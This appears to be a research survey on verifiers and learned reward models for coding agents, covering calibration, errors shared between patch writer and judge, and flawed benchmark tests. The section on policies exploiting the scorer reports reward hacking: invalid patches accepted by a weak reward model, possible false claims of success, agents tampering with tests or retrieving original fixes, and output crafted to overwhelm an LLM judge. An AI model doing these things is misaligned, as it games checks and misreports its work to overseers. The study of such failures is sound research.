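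Training with the poorly calibrated model left the policy 8 to 16 points below the one trained with SWE-RM alone, a gap far too large for this uncertainty to explain. But the two reward models differ in more than calibration. Shum and colleagues trained the poorly calibrated one on 5,000 examples, all of them attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 at issues from SWE-rebench, compared with about 100,000 examples for SWE-RM. The results show that a reward model trained on a small dataset can seriously harm training even if it selects patches well, but they don't show that recalibrating its scores would fix the problem.

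### Training without the tests

For code that can't run, the learned verdict has to be the whole reward. Zeng and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the model that they had fine-tuned on Dockerless's selection. They used GRPO for 50 steps, with eight attempts per issue, and averaged two Dockerless scores for each final patch. They compared Dockerless with the learned verifier from DeepSWE and with real tests:

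| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE's learned verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

On Verified, Dockerless came within 0.4 points, or two issues, of real tests. But real tests added only 1.8 points to the starting model, so any reward that did no harm would have finished close to them. There was more room for a difference on Multilingual, where real tests added 3.6 points and Dockerless added 2.3. On Pro, neither reward changed the result much.

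Besides using a different reward, the real-test run trained its agent in full environments, which may explain some of its small advantage. Dockerless takes the reference patch as input, so the experiment applies to issues that developers have already solved.

Training with DeepSWE's verifier didn't collapse, but it brought no improvement on any of the three benchmarks. In Shum and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-Coder models, this verifier had a calibration error of 0.12 to 0.14, compared with about 0.05 for SWE-RM. Training with a mediocre reward model may therefore be useless rather than harmful, at least over 50 steps.

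Dockerless mainly saves the work of building an environment for each repository. It saves little time during training, because the agent took 2,308 seconds on average for each attempt, while scoring took only 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the reward. Dockerless was slower at scoring than DeepSWE's verifier.

Sun and colleagues trained two models entirely in SWE-World, with simulated command output and predicted test verdicts. A related group, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained the same two base models with real containers and tests:

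| Model and training environment | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-World | 25.6% | 30.0% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, real tests | 27.6% | 33.4% | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, SWE-World | 52.0% | 55.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, real tests | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved models about four fifths as much with predicted verdicts as with real ones. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned models started from different levels and the differences in gain are small, but it suggests that a verifier with about 75% accuracy can support useful training. However, SWE-World's reward model is given the developers' tests and the reference patch, and a verifier without them might make more mistakes.

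Real tests don't guarantee stable training either. In an early version of their experiment, Song and colleagues gave zero reward to attempts that ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted a patch. About 20% of attempts ended this way, and 24.3% of those had already solved the issue when tested. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. They solved the problem by submitting whatever patch existed at the cut-off and giving it half the normal reward if it passed. Sun and colleagues also halved the reward of attempts that ended without a submission.

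### When the policy exploits the scorer

Rare verifier errors that hardly matter in selection can become common during training. In selection, the verifier scores a fixed set of attempts. In training, an incorrect attempt that gets a high score has a positive advantage, so the policy produces more attempts like it. If those also get high scores, the average reward rises while the patches get worse, which is known as reward hacking.

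This could happen with a verifier that reads the whole trajectory, as SWE-RM does, because the trajectory includes the agent's claims about its own work. Suppose two attempts at the `median` bug end with the same incorrect patch, but one also states that every edge case now passes. If the verifier scores that attempt 0.6 and the other 0.4, their advantages in a group of two are +1 and −1. Because the patches are identical, training reinforces the claim and whatever else distinguishes the two trajectories.

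This risk is plausible because *R2E-Gym*'s verifier attended to an agent's statement that its fix worked. But nobody appears to have measured how often coding agents learn to falsely claim success when a learned verifier provides the reward. Shum and colleagues report that training collapsed with their weaker verifier, but they don't describe the agent's comments at that point.

The clearest reported case of a coding agent exploiting a learned verifier involves one that doesn't read the agent's comments. Sun and colleagues trained a policy with a version of SWE-World's reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the number of turns per attempt fell sharply, and they found that the policy was submitting short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted as correct. When they used the version that reasons before predicting the test report, the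 reward rose steadily and attempts became only slightly shorter.

Without reasoning, the reward model was hardly more accurate than always predicting success, so the failure shows what happens with a very weak verifier. Sun and colleagues describe the failure from training curves and don't report how many accepted patches were invalid at each stage.

Experiments outside software repair suggest that stronger verifiers are harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as judges of medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the judge's and panel's scores rose together. The panel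 still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly marked as satisfied, but this share didn't grow. GPT-4o-mini's agreement rate is close to the accuracy of SWE-World's reward models. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but 75% accuracy may not be enough to prevent reward hacking over a long training run.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage more exactly, using rules for allowing or blocking actions. A program can compute the correct reward for every answer about such rules. Training with an overly lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training with an exact one in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

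Researchers have tried several remedies besides more accurate verdicts:

- **Checking the form of the output.** In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These overwhelmed the language model that judged them and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.
- **Hiding the agent's comments.** Dockerless and SWE-World judge only the final patch, so a closing claim in the trajectory can't affect the score. A misleading comment inside the changed code still could, and SWE-World's failure shows that a policy can exploit a verifier without any such claims.
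- **Letting tests limit the score.** In the combined reward for SWE-RM, no learned score can lift a failed patch above one that passes. This protects against exploitation only where good tests exist.
- **Observing behaviour.** For web pages, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found that a judge reading only the code could be exploited through longer output. A judge that operated the page in a browser resisted this.

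*The Verification Horizon* also applied monitoring to agents rewarded by real tests. Some of these agents found the original fix online or tampered with the tests. The Qwen Team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored each trajectory for forbidden shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of issues resolved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share resolved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total share resolved fell by almost eight percentage points, so the agent would have looked worse on test results alone.

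Training reinforces only the shortcuts that increase reward. In the Qwen Team's data, attempts that retrieved parts of the original solution passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts and 41.5% for attempts that tampered with the evaluation program. A learned verifier would reward its own set of shortcuts, which developers can find by checking which behaviours are associated with incorrect patches that score highly.

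*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep updating the verifier. The published runs with learned rewards are too short to test this claim well. The Dockerless run lasted 50 steps, long enough to reveal a collapse as fast as SWE-World's but not a slower one. Updating a learned verifier also requires correct labels for the policy's newest attempts, and these normally come from running tests. A team that trains on code without tests would still need some well-tested repositories to check whether high-scoring patches are still correct.

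## Errors shared by the model that writes a fix and the model that judges it

A verifier can catch a mistake in a fix only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself. Suppose a user reports that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 2, which is too low, but doesn't say what the answer should be. A language model could conclude that the function should return the upper of the two middle values and write a patch that returns 3. If the same model also writes the reproduction test, the test may well expect 3. That test would fail on the old code and pass on the patched code, so the incorrect patch would appear to be correct.

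A policy and a verifier can come to share an error in four ways:

- Both misread the issue in the same way, as in this example.
- A model writes the tests after the patch and fits them to what the patch does.
- A model acting as judge prefers code that looks like its own.
- A learned scorer has trained mostly on attempts by one family of models and misjudges attempts by others.

### What a shared error costs

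Suppose 60% of a policy's patches are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct patches and 20% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 patches, it accepts 54 correct and 8 incorrect ones, so 87% (54/62) of the accepted patches are correct.

Now suppose that half of the 40 incorrect patches come from a misreading that the verifier shares, and that it accepts 90% of those. It then accepts 18 of these 20 patches and 4 of the other 20:

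share of accepted patches that are correct = 54 / (54 + 18 + 4) = 71%.

The verifier also accepts 76 patches, up from 62, so a team with no other tests might conclude that its agent had improved.

Adding verifiers doesn't help much if they all share the misreading. The table shows the share of accepted patches that are correct when every verifier has to accept a patch and their other errors are unrelated:

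| Verifiers that must all accept | No shared misreading | Half of the incorrect patches come from a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 71% |
| 2 | 97% | 74% |
| 3 | 99% | 75% |

In the last column, adding verifiers cannot raise the figure above 75%, because they accept patches based on the misreading at the same rate as correct ones. There is one such patch for every three correct ones.

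The rates are invented, and nobody appears to have measured what fraction of incorrect patches come from misreadings that a verifier shares. A published error rate already includes any errors that the verifier shared with the policy in that experiment. Applying the rate to a different policy is risky because that policy's mistakes may overlap more with the verifier's.

### Misreading the issue in the same way

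Human programmers share errors too. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among their outputs hides individual faults. The vote is most useful if the programs fail on different inputs, but in a 1986 experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs often failed on the same ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. The developer tests in SWE-bench may have the same weakness, because they come from the same pull request as the reference patch.

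*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification for missile-defence software. It covered 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, with 23 models. Groups of programs that voted were more reliable on average than single programs, so the failures can't have coincided completely.

The same problem can affect a patch and its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misunderstands a specification, its code and tests can agree while both are wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misunderstanding, for example from the first agent's code or explanation. Two sessions of one model may also make the same mistake without any contact, because they share training data. The paper leaves open whether separate sessions are enough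 or the models must also differ.

*Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a case in which an incorrect model-written patch passed a model-written test. The patch was for an issue with `escapeseq`, a Django template filter. The developers' test covered two locations, but the generated test covered only one and did not account for the effect of `mark_safe`, a function that exempts text from escaping. The model may have overlooked the same requirement twice, or it may have written too few tests, and a single case can't show which.

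### Evidence from outside code repair

The best measurements of how often models share errors come from multiple-choice questions, not patches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

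Random choice is a weak baseline, because people would also tend to pick the more tempting wrong options. But the differences in agreement between pairs of models are informative. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, between models with the same base architecture, and, even after accounting for those similarities, between more accurate models.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge lost credit for questions that they answered correctly and the judge got wrong.

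Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that had no answer key. They first needed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy, since two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right on 80% of questions, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4% by chance, for an expected agreement of 68%. The basic formula is

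similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If these two models actually agree on 84% of questions, their similarity is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities each model gave to its answers.

Nine judges then marked written answers to 8,707 questions, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, with 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes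 became more alike as the models became more capable.

These percentages don't carry over to code. A patch can be wrong in far more than three ways, and a verifier with access to the repository can use evidence that was unavailable to these judges. The studies also used models from 2025 or earlier. Even so, their results make it unwise to assume that two models' errors are unrelated just because the models have different names.

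### Tests fitted to the patch

A model can also copy an error from a patch into a test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. Among the solutions that ran but gave wrong results, the researchers discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept at most one per task, the one that failed the fewest.

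Each model then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written in a new session from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

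This can happen even when the model did not write the code in the same session. In another experiment, every condition started with a new session, and adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by just another 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant for any model. The models therefore seem to have taken the expected behaviour mainly from the code, even when they also had the description.

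Asking a model to summarise the code, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. With self-checking, Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Tests from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than the others did, even though they often executed it less. This suggests that the main difference is in the expected values. A test that calls `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` reaches the fault whatever value it expects, but it detects the fault only if it expects 2.5.

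The models missed about three quarters of these faults even without seeing the code. That is partly because the cases were selected to be hard, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining misses came from misreading the task.

### What agents' own checks test

Xu and Wu's study of GPT-5.6 Sol gives more direct evidence because it covers repairs to real repositories. It used 110 issues from 64 repositories, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, whose issues were filed after the model's training data ended. The agent attempted each issue twice under each of three conditions: no added messages, a general reminder about evidence, and feedback from running its checks on the original code. Of 660 planned runs, 643 finished.

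They recorded 3,730 checks. Before replaying each one on the original code and the developers' fix, they removed the agent's changes to the program but kept its test files. The 2,548 comparable checks that passed on the agent's version fell into four groups:

| On the original code | On the developers' fix | Number of checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| fails | fails | 370 | 14.5% |
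| passes | passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| passes | fails | 30 | 1.2% |

The last two groups are the 46.0% that give no information about the bug. In an example from Xu and Wu, an agent repairs a date-formatting function and then checks only that the output is a string, which was also true before the repair.

The 370 checks in the second row are the most relevant to shared errors. They fail on the original code and pass on the agent's patch, so they appear to confirm the patch, but they also fail on the developers' fix. They make up 26.9% of the 1,377 checks that detected a difference between the original code and the patch. The test that expects `median` to return 3 would belong in this row.

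That share isn't the rate of shared errors. Xu and Wu attribute these checks to implementation details of the agent's patch, and a check can depend on such a detail even when the patch is correct. Such a check would wrongly reject other correct fixes, but it wouldn't have approved a bad one. The count also leaves out shared omissions, where neither the patch nor any check covers some part of the issue. No other model wrote checks for the same patches, so the study can't show how much changing the model would help.

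The quality of the checks varied with the model and the workflow. On a subset of 20 issues, 18.9% of ordinary runs with GPT-5.6 Sol had passing checks but none that could detect the bug, compared with 40.5% for a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Sol's share fell to 8.3% when it had to submit a plan first and complete a separate verification phase. These figures are rough because each setting had only about 40 runs.

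### A preference for familiar code

A judge that reads a patch without running it might favour patches written in its own style. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds this problem in much of the earlier research.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had several models judge the same pairs of short Python programs without telling them which model wrote each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Haiku's program in 63.4% of the same pairs, 11.8 percentage points less often. The gap was about as large when both programs passed the tests or both failed, so a difference in correctness doesn't explain it.

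Haiku's preference seems to have been mostly for documentation, since it also favoured documented programs when neither program was its own. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, documentation and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names, the difference fell to −1.1 points. GPT-5 showed no preference for its own programs over DeepSeek's even before these changes, and Haiku showed none when the other program came from Gemini.

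This suggests that a preference for familiar code is a smaller problem than a shared misreading, but the evidence is limited to four pairs of models, most of them small or fast, and programs that averaged between 7 and 20 lines. Patches usually have to follow a repository's existing style, which leaves less room for a model's own habits. But a verifier that reads the whole trajectory is exposed to much more of the agent's writing, including its claims of success.

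### Scorers trained on one family's attempts

A learned scorer could also know one family of models better than others. Shum and colleagues tested this while developing SWE-RM. They trained scorers on attempts by the policy they would later judge (Qwen3-Coder-Flash or Qwen3-Coder-Max), on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture:

| Training attempts | Flash, AUC | Flash, calibration error | Flash, Best@32 | Max, AUC | Max, calibration error | Max, Best@32 |
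|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

The mixture had the best AUC for both policies, by about 0.02. AUC was almost the same with only the policy's own attempts as with only Claude's. Selection results differed by at most 1.4 points, or seven issues, and the mixture was slightly worse than the alternatives for Max. Mixing sources looks sensible for ranking attempts, but this experiment gives little reason to expect better selection.

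It also doesn't show whether a scorer overlooks mistakes made by its own model family. Every scorer started from a Qwen model and judged only Qwen attempts, so all of them could share misreadings with the policies. Training a scorer on different attempts doesn't remove what it had already learned. A direct test would build one scorer from a Qwen model and another from a different family, then have each judge attempts by both families.

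Training the scorer on the policy's own attempts may even reduce shared errors, because the labels come from developer tests, which mark the policy's typical mistakes as failures. Scoring a policy that is absent from the training data may be riskier. SWE-RM also scored attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which wasn't among the agents that supplied its training data. On these attempts, its AUC was 0.748, compared with 0.783 for Flash and 0.768 for Max, and its calibration error was 0.080 instead of about 0.05. It still selected better than the other verifiers in the comparison. OpenHands-LM is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, so this result is only weak evidence about other model families.

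### What running a test can settle

Running a test catches errors in reasoning about what code does, such as wrongly assuming that `summary` calls `median`. If a test expects 2.5 and the patched `median` returns 3, the test fails even if every model involved judges the patch correct. A verifier that only predicts the test result lacks this protection because it may make the same errors as the policy.

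Running the code also exposes mistakes about what a project contains. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that generated patches and generated tests both referred to functions that don't exist and left out necessary imports. The errors in both come from a poor understanding of the surrounding project, but they usually cause a crash, which is hard to mistake for a successful fix.

Running the code can't correct a wrong expected value, such as the 3 in the `median` example. The risk of such an error should be higher when the model has to infer what the user wanted than when the issue states the correct result or reports a crash.

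### Remedies

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have the model write tests before it sees a patch. Konstantinou and colleagues found an advantage for all five models, even when they made the task descriptions vaguer. On one of their benchmarks, tests written from vague descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the full description and the faulty code. This remedy only requires a separate session without the patch, but a model can still misread the issue both when writing the fix and when writing the tests. The advantage can also disappear if the model later edits a failing test to suit the patch, so *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends that experiments record such revisions. Using candidate patches to choose among tests, as e-Otter++ and DPIAgent do, also makes the tests somewhat less independent of the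 patches.

Using a judge from another model family has weaker support. In Kim and colleagues' four-option data, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. For two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated rate was about 74%. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. It is therefore reasonable to avoid a judge closely related to the policy, but choosing one from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent.

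A more independent judge may also be a worse one. Suppose a judge from another family accepts 60% of the patches based on the misreading, instead of the 90% in the earlier calculation. The share of accepted patches that are correct then rises from 71% to 77%. If the new judge also accepts 40% of the other incorrect patches instead of 20%, the share rises only to 73%. Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists for judging a Qwen model's patches worked much worse when another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, wrote them than when Claude did. But Qwen3-32B was also weaker than Claude, so the result doesn't show whether model family or ability caused the difference.

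Several independent readings of the issue could reveal an ambiguity before it affects the verdict. Separate sessions might each state the expected result for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` without seeing a patch. If some answer 2.5 and others 3, a developer can decide which is right. The results from N-version programming suggest that such disagreements will expose some errors, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to treat agreement as proof. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* proposes an experiment that would vary the model, the prompt, the source of the requirements and access to the patch. This suggests that the value of independent readings for judging patches is still largely untested.

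Mutation checks measure whether a test can detect deliberate faults. *OmniCode* (2026) uses a related method for solved issues, accepting a generated test only if it passes on the reference patch and fails on every one of a set of plausible but incorrect patches. This would reject the test that expects 3, which fails on the reference patch. An open issue has no reference patch, so a developer can only alter the candidate patch and check whether the test then fails. This can expose a weak test, but not a misreading shared by the test and the candidate. If the candidate returns 3, versions altered to return 2 or 4 will both fail the test, so the test will look effective although its expected value is wrong.

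Xu and Wu ran each passing check on the original code and told the agent the result. This method has the same limit, but it works on open issues and takes a median of only 11 seconds per run. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a general reminder seemed to help just as much as this feedback, although the comparison was small.

Human reviewers can know things the models don't, such as what the user or maintainer intended. Reviewing a sample may be enough to reveal a serious problem. If a developer checks 100 randomly chosen accepted patches and finds 71 correct, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 80%, which excludes the 87% expected without shared errors. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend using correct labels to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it judges. People can share a misreading too, so reviewers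 should write down the expected behaviour before they look at the patch or its tests.

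## Whether the reported accuracy holds in repositories without tests

Researchers usually grade verifiers with developer tests, so nearly every published accuracy figure comes from popular, well-tested projects, most of them in Python. Repositories without tests most need a substitute verifier, but researchers cannot grade one there this way. The indirect evidence suggests that the published figures may not hold there.

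### Errors in the developer tests

Developer tests can be wrong in two directions. A weak test passes an incorrect patch, and an overly strict one fails a correct patch.

*UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench issues. A program then flagged patches that had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on the new ones, and two reviewers checked whether the original tests were at fault. They found insufficient tests for 36 issues, 23 of them in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. One issue was a request for a curve-fitting function in seaborn to handle missing data. The developers' test covered only points with both coordinates missing, so a patch passed even though it raised an error when just one was missing.

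SWE-bench had counted 345 incorrect patches as correct, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Some passed because the tests were weak, and others because SWE-bench's program for reading test logs made mistakes, for example when a log entry ran over two lines. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 incorrect patches and correcting the log reader exposed 79, with a small overlap.

The effect on the leading agents was small. Amazon's agent, which had ranked first on Verified, lost seven of its 275 passes, or 2.5%. Seven is a minimum, because GPT-4o's tests expose only the bugs they trigger.

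*UTBoost* started from patches that had passed, so it could not find tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found such tests. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or issue text of 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the issue did not mention. For example, one issue asked for pyreverse, a diagram tool, to read Python type hints. The developers' tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which their fix introduced, so a correct patch without a function by that name fails.

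The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests should be most common. Weak tests are more likely in problems that models usually pass, and the audit left those out.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and only these received a closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on how often the tests were too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

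Such errors can make a verifier's correct judgments count as mistakes. If the developers' test for the `median` bug checks only lists of four values, the patch that handles only those lists passes, and the evaluation marks a verifier wrong for rejecting it. If the test imports a helper function that only the developers' fix contains, a correct patch without that helper fails, and the evaluation marks a verifier wrong for accepting it.

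Suppose that 60 of 100 patches are correct, but the tests reject six of the correct ones and pass four of the 40 incorrect ones. A perfect verifier would accept 54 of the 58 patches that pass the tests (93%) and reject 36 of the 42 that fail (86%). For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of these two rates, so the perfect verifier scores 0.89. A verifier that repeated every mistake in the tests would score 1 despite misjudging ten patches.

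Label errors lower a verifier's measured accuracy when its own errors are unrelated to them, and raise it when the verifier makes the same errors. Dockerless and SWE-World's reward model may share more of these errors than other verifiers do, because they have access to the developers' solution, including its helper functions.

Memorised solutions could also inflate the reported accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified's fixes from memory. A verifier built on such a model might recall the developers' fix for a public Django issue, but not for one in a private repository. OpenAI did not test the models as verifiers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

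### The same verifier on different test sets

Shum and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested the learned verifiers from SWE-Gym and DeepSWE. The AUC values differ widely, even when the issues come from the same benchmark:

| Evaluation | Patches judged | SWE-Gym's verifier | DeepSWE's learned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, by OpenHands-LM-32B | 0.718 | 0.732 |
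| Shum and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, by Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 0.776 | 0.758 |
| Shum and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, by Qwen3-Coder-Max | 0.752 | 0.740 |
| Zeng and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, by several models | 0.610 | 0.667 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Multi-SWE-bench Flash, by several models | 0.537 | 0.629 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC of SWE-Gym's verifier was 0.11 to 0.17 lower in the second evaluation. With 250 correct and 250 incorrect patches, the standard error is about 0.025, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two verifiers also switched rank. SWE-Gym's scored slightly higher on both sets of Qwen3-Coder patches but clearly lower in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

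In the second evaluation, the OpenHands critic scored 0.486 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.522 on the multi-language set, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues cite it as the critic trained on real-world outcomes. In its developers' own experiment, that critic had selected well from a mixture of attempts by two Claude models.

Zeng and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches, but that probably doesn't explain the drop. The expected AUC doesn't depend on this ratio, and Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts were already almost balanced.

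The choice of patches probably matters more. Shum and colleagues pooled one model's 32 attempts at every issue, which raises a verifier's score if it can recognise easy issues. Zeng and colleagues' smaller mixture of models may have weakened this effect. The effect was only about 0.04 in Iyengar's measurements of *R2E-Gym*'s verifier, so it could explain only part of the drop.

Mixing models can also lower AUC if the verifier favors one model's patches. Suppose it ranks the patches within each model perfectly but scores every patch by model X above every patch by model Y, perhaps because X writes more confident comments. If both models supply equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches, a quarter of the correct-incorrect pairs match a correct patch by Y with an incorrect one by X. The verifier ranks all of those pairs wrongly, so its AUC is 1 for each model alone but 0.75 for the two combined.

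The trajectories also differed in format. Shum and colleagues ran every agent in OpenHands, while Zeng and colleagues took half of their trajectories from SWE-agent, which has different prompts and tools. Length may also have affected the results, because SWE-Gym's verifier can read only 32,000 tokens, and it isn't clear how either team handled longer trajectories.

The further drop on the multi-language set may be because its patches are harder to judge. Training only on Python could also explain the drop for SWE-Gym's and DeepSWE's verifiers. But GPT-5.4, a general model with no special training as a verifier, lost 16.4 points, more than any other. Dockerless lost 8.9 points even though its training data included other languages.

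Neither evaluation varied these factors one at a time, so a team can't calculate how much accuracy a verifier would lose on the team's own code. If AUC can fall by more than 0.1 between two sets of patches for the same benchmark, a similar drop on an unfamiliar private repository is plausible.

### Fewer incorrect patches to find

Stronger agents make verifiers harder to evaluate because they produce fewer failing patches. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and by September the best models had reached about 97%. If a model with that score writes one patch for each of the 500 issues, only about 15 patches fail the tests. A verifier that accepted three of those 15 would have a measured false-acceptance rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 45%.

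Some of those 15 patches may also be correct, because the tests for about 82 problems have serious flaws. OpenAI calls these problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet a model that passes 97% of the benchmark must pass at least 67 of them, and memorization is a likely reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a Django parameter, `edit_only`, that wasn't explicitly requested in the issue, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. A score of 97% is therefore weak evidence that the same agent would rarely fail on private code.

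How useful a verifier is also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones:

| Share of patches that are correct | Share of accepted patches that are correct | Share of rejected patches that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99% | 20% |
| 30% | 66% | 95% |

97% of the stronger agent's patches are correct, and so are four out of five of those the verifier rejects. With the weaker agent, the same verifier more than doubles the share of correct patches. A verifier that seems to add little on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be valuable in a repository where the agent often fails.

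Moving to a harder benchmark helps only for a while. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That leaves about 144 of the 731 tasks unsolved, fewer than the 200 to 249 that OpenAI's reviewers judged broken. Researchers can also collect incorrect patches from weaker models, but a verifier that catches their crude mistakes may miss the subtler ones a strong model makes.

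### Private code at Google

Two studies of Google's internal code give some idea of how the bugs in public benchmarks differ from a company's own. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 fixed bugs from Google's issue tracker with those in SWE-bench. Only 18% of Google's reports contained at least two terms that looked like names from the code, against about 60% in SWE-bench. About 40% of Google's fixes changed fewer than 100 lines, while almost all of those in SWE-bench did. The most common languages among Google's bugs were Java, C++, TypeScript, Kotlin and Python.

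They then built a smaller, easier set of bugs for testing a repair agent called Passerine. They left out bugs whose reports had screenshots, whose fixes were 150 lines or more, or whose tests required a name or value that nobody could infer from the report or the code. They kept bugs reported by people only if the fix also changed a test file, and they checked that the tests for these bugs failed before the fix and passed after it.

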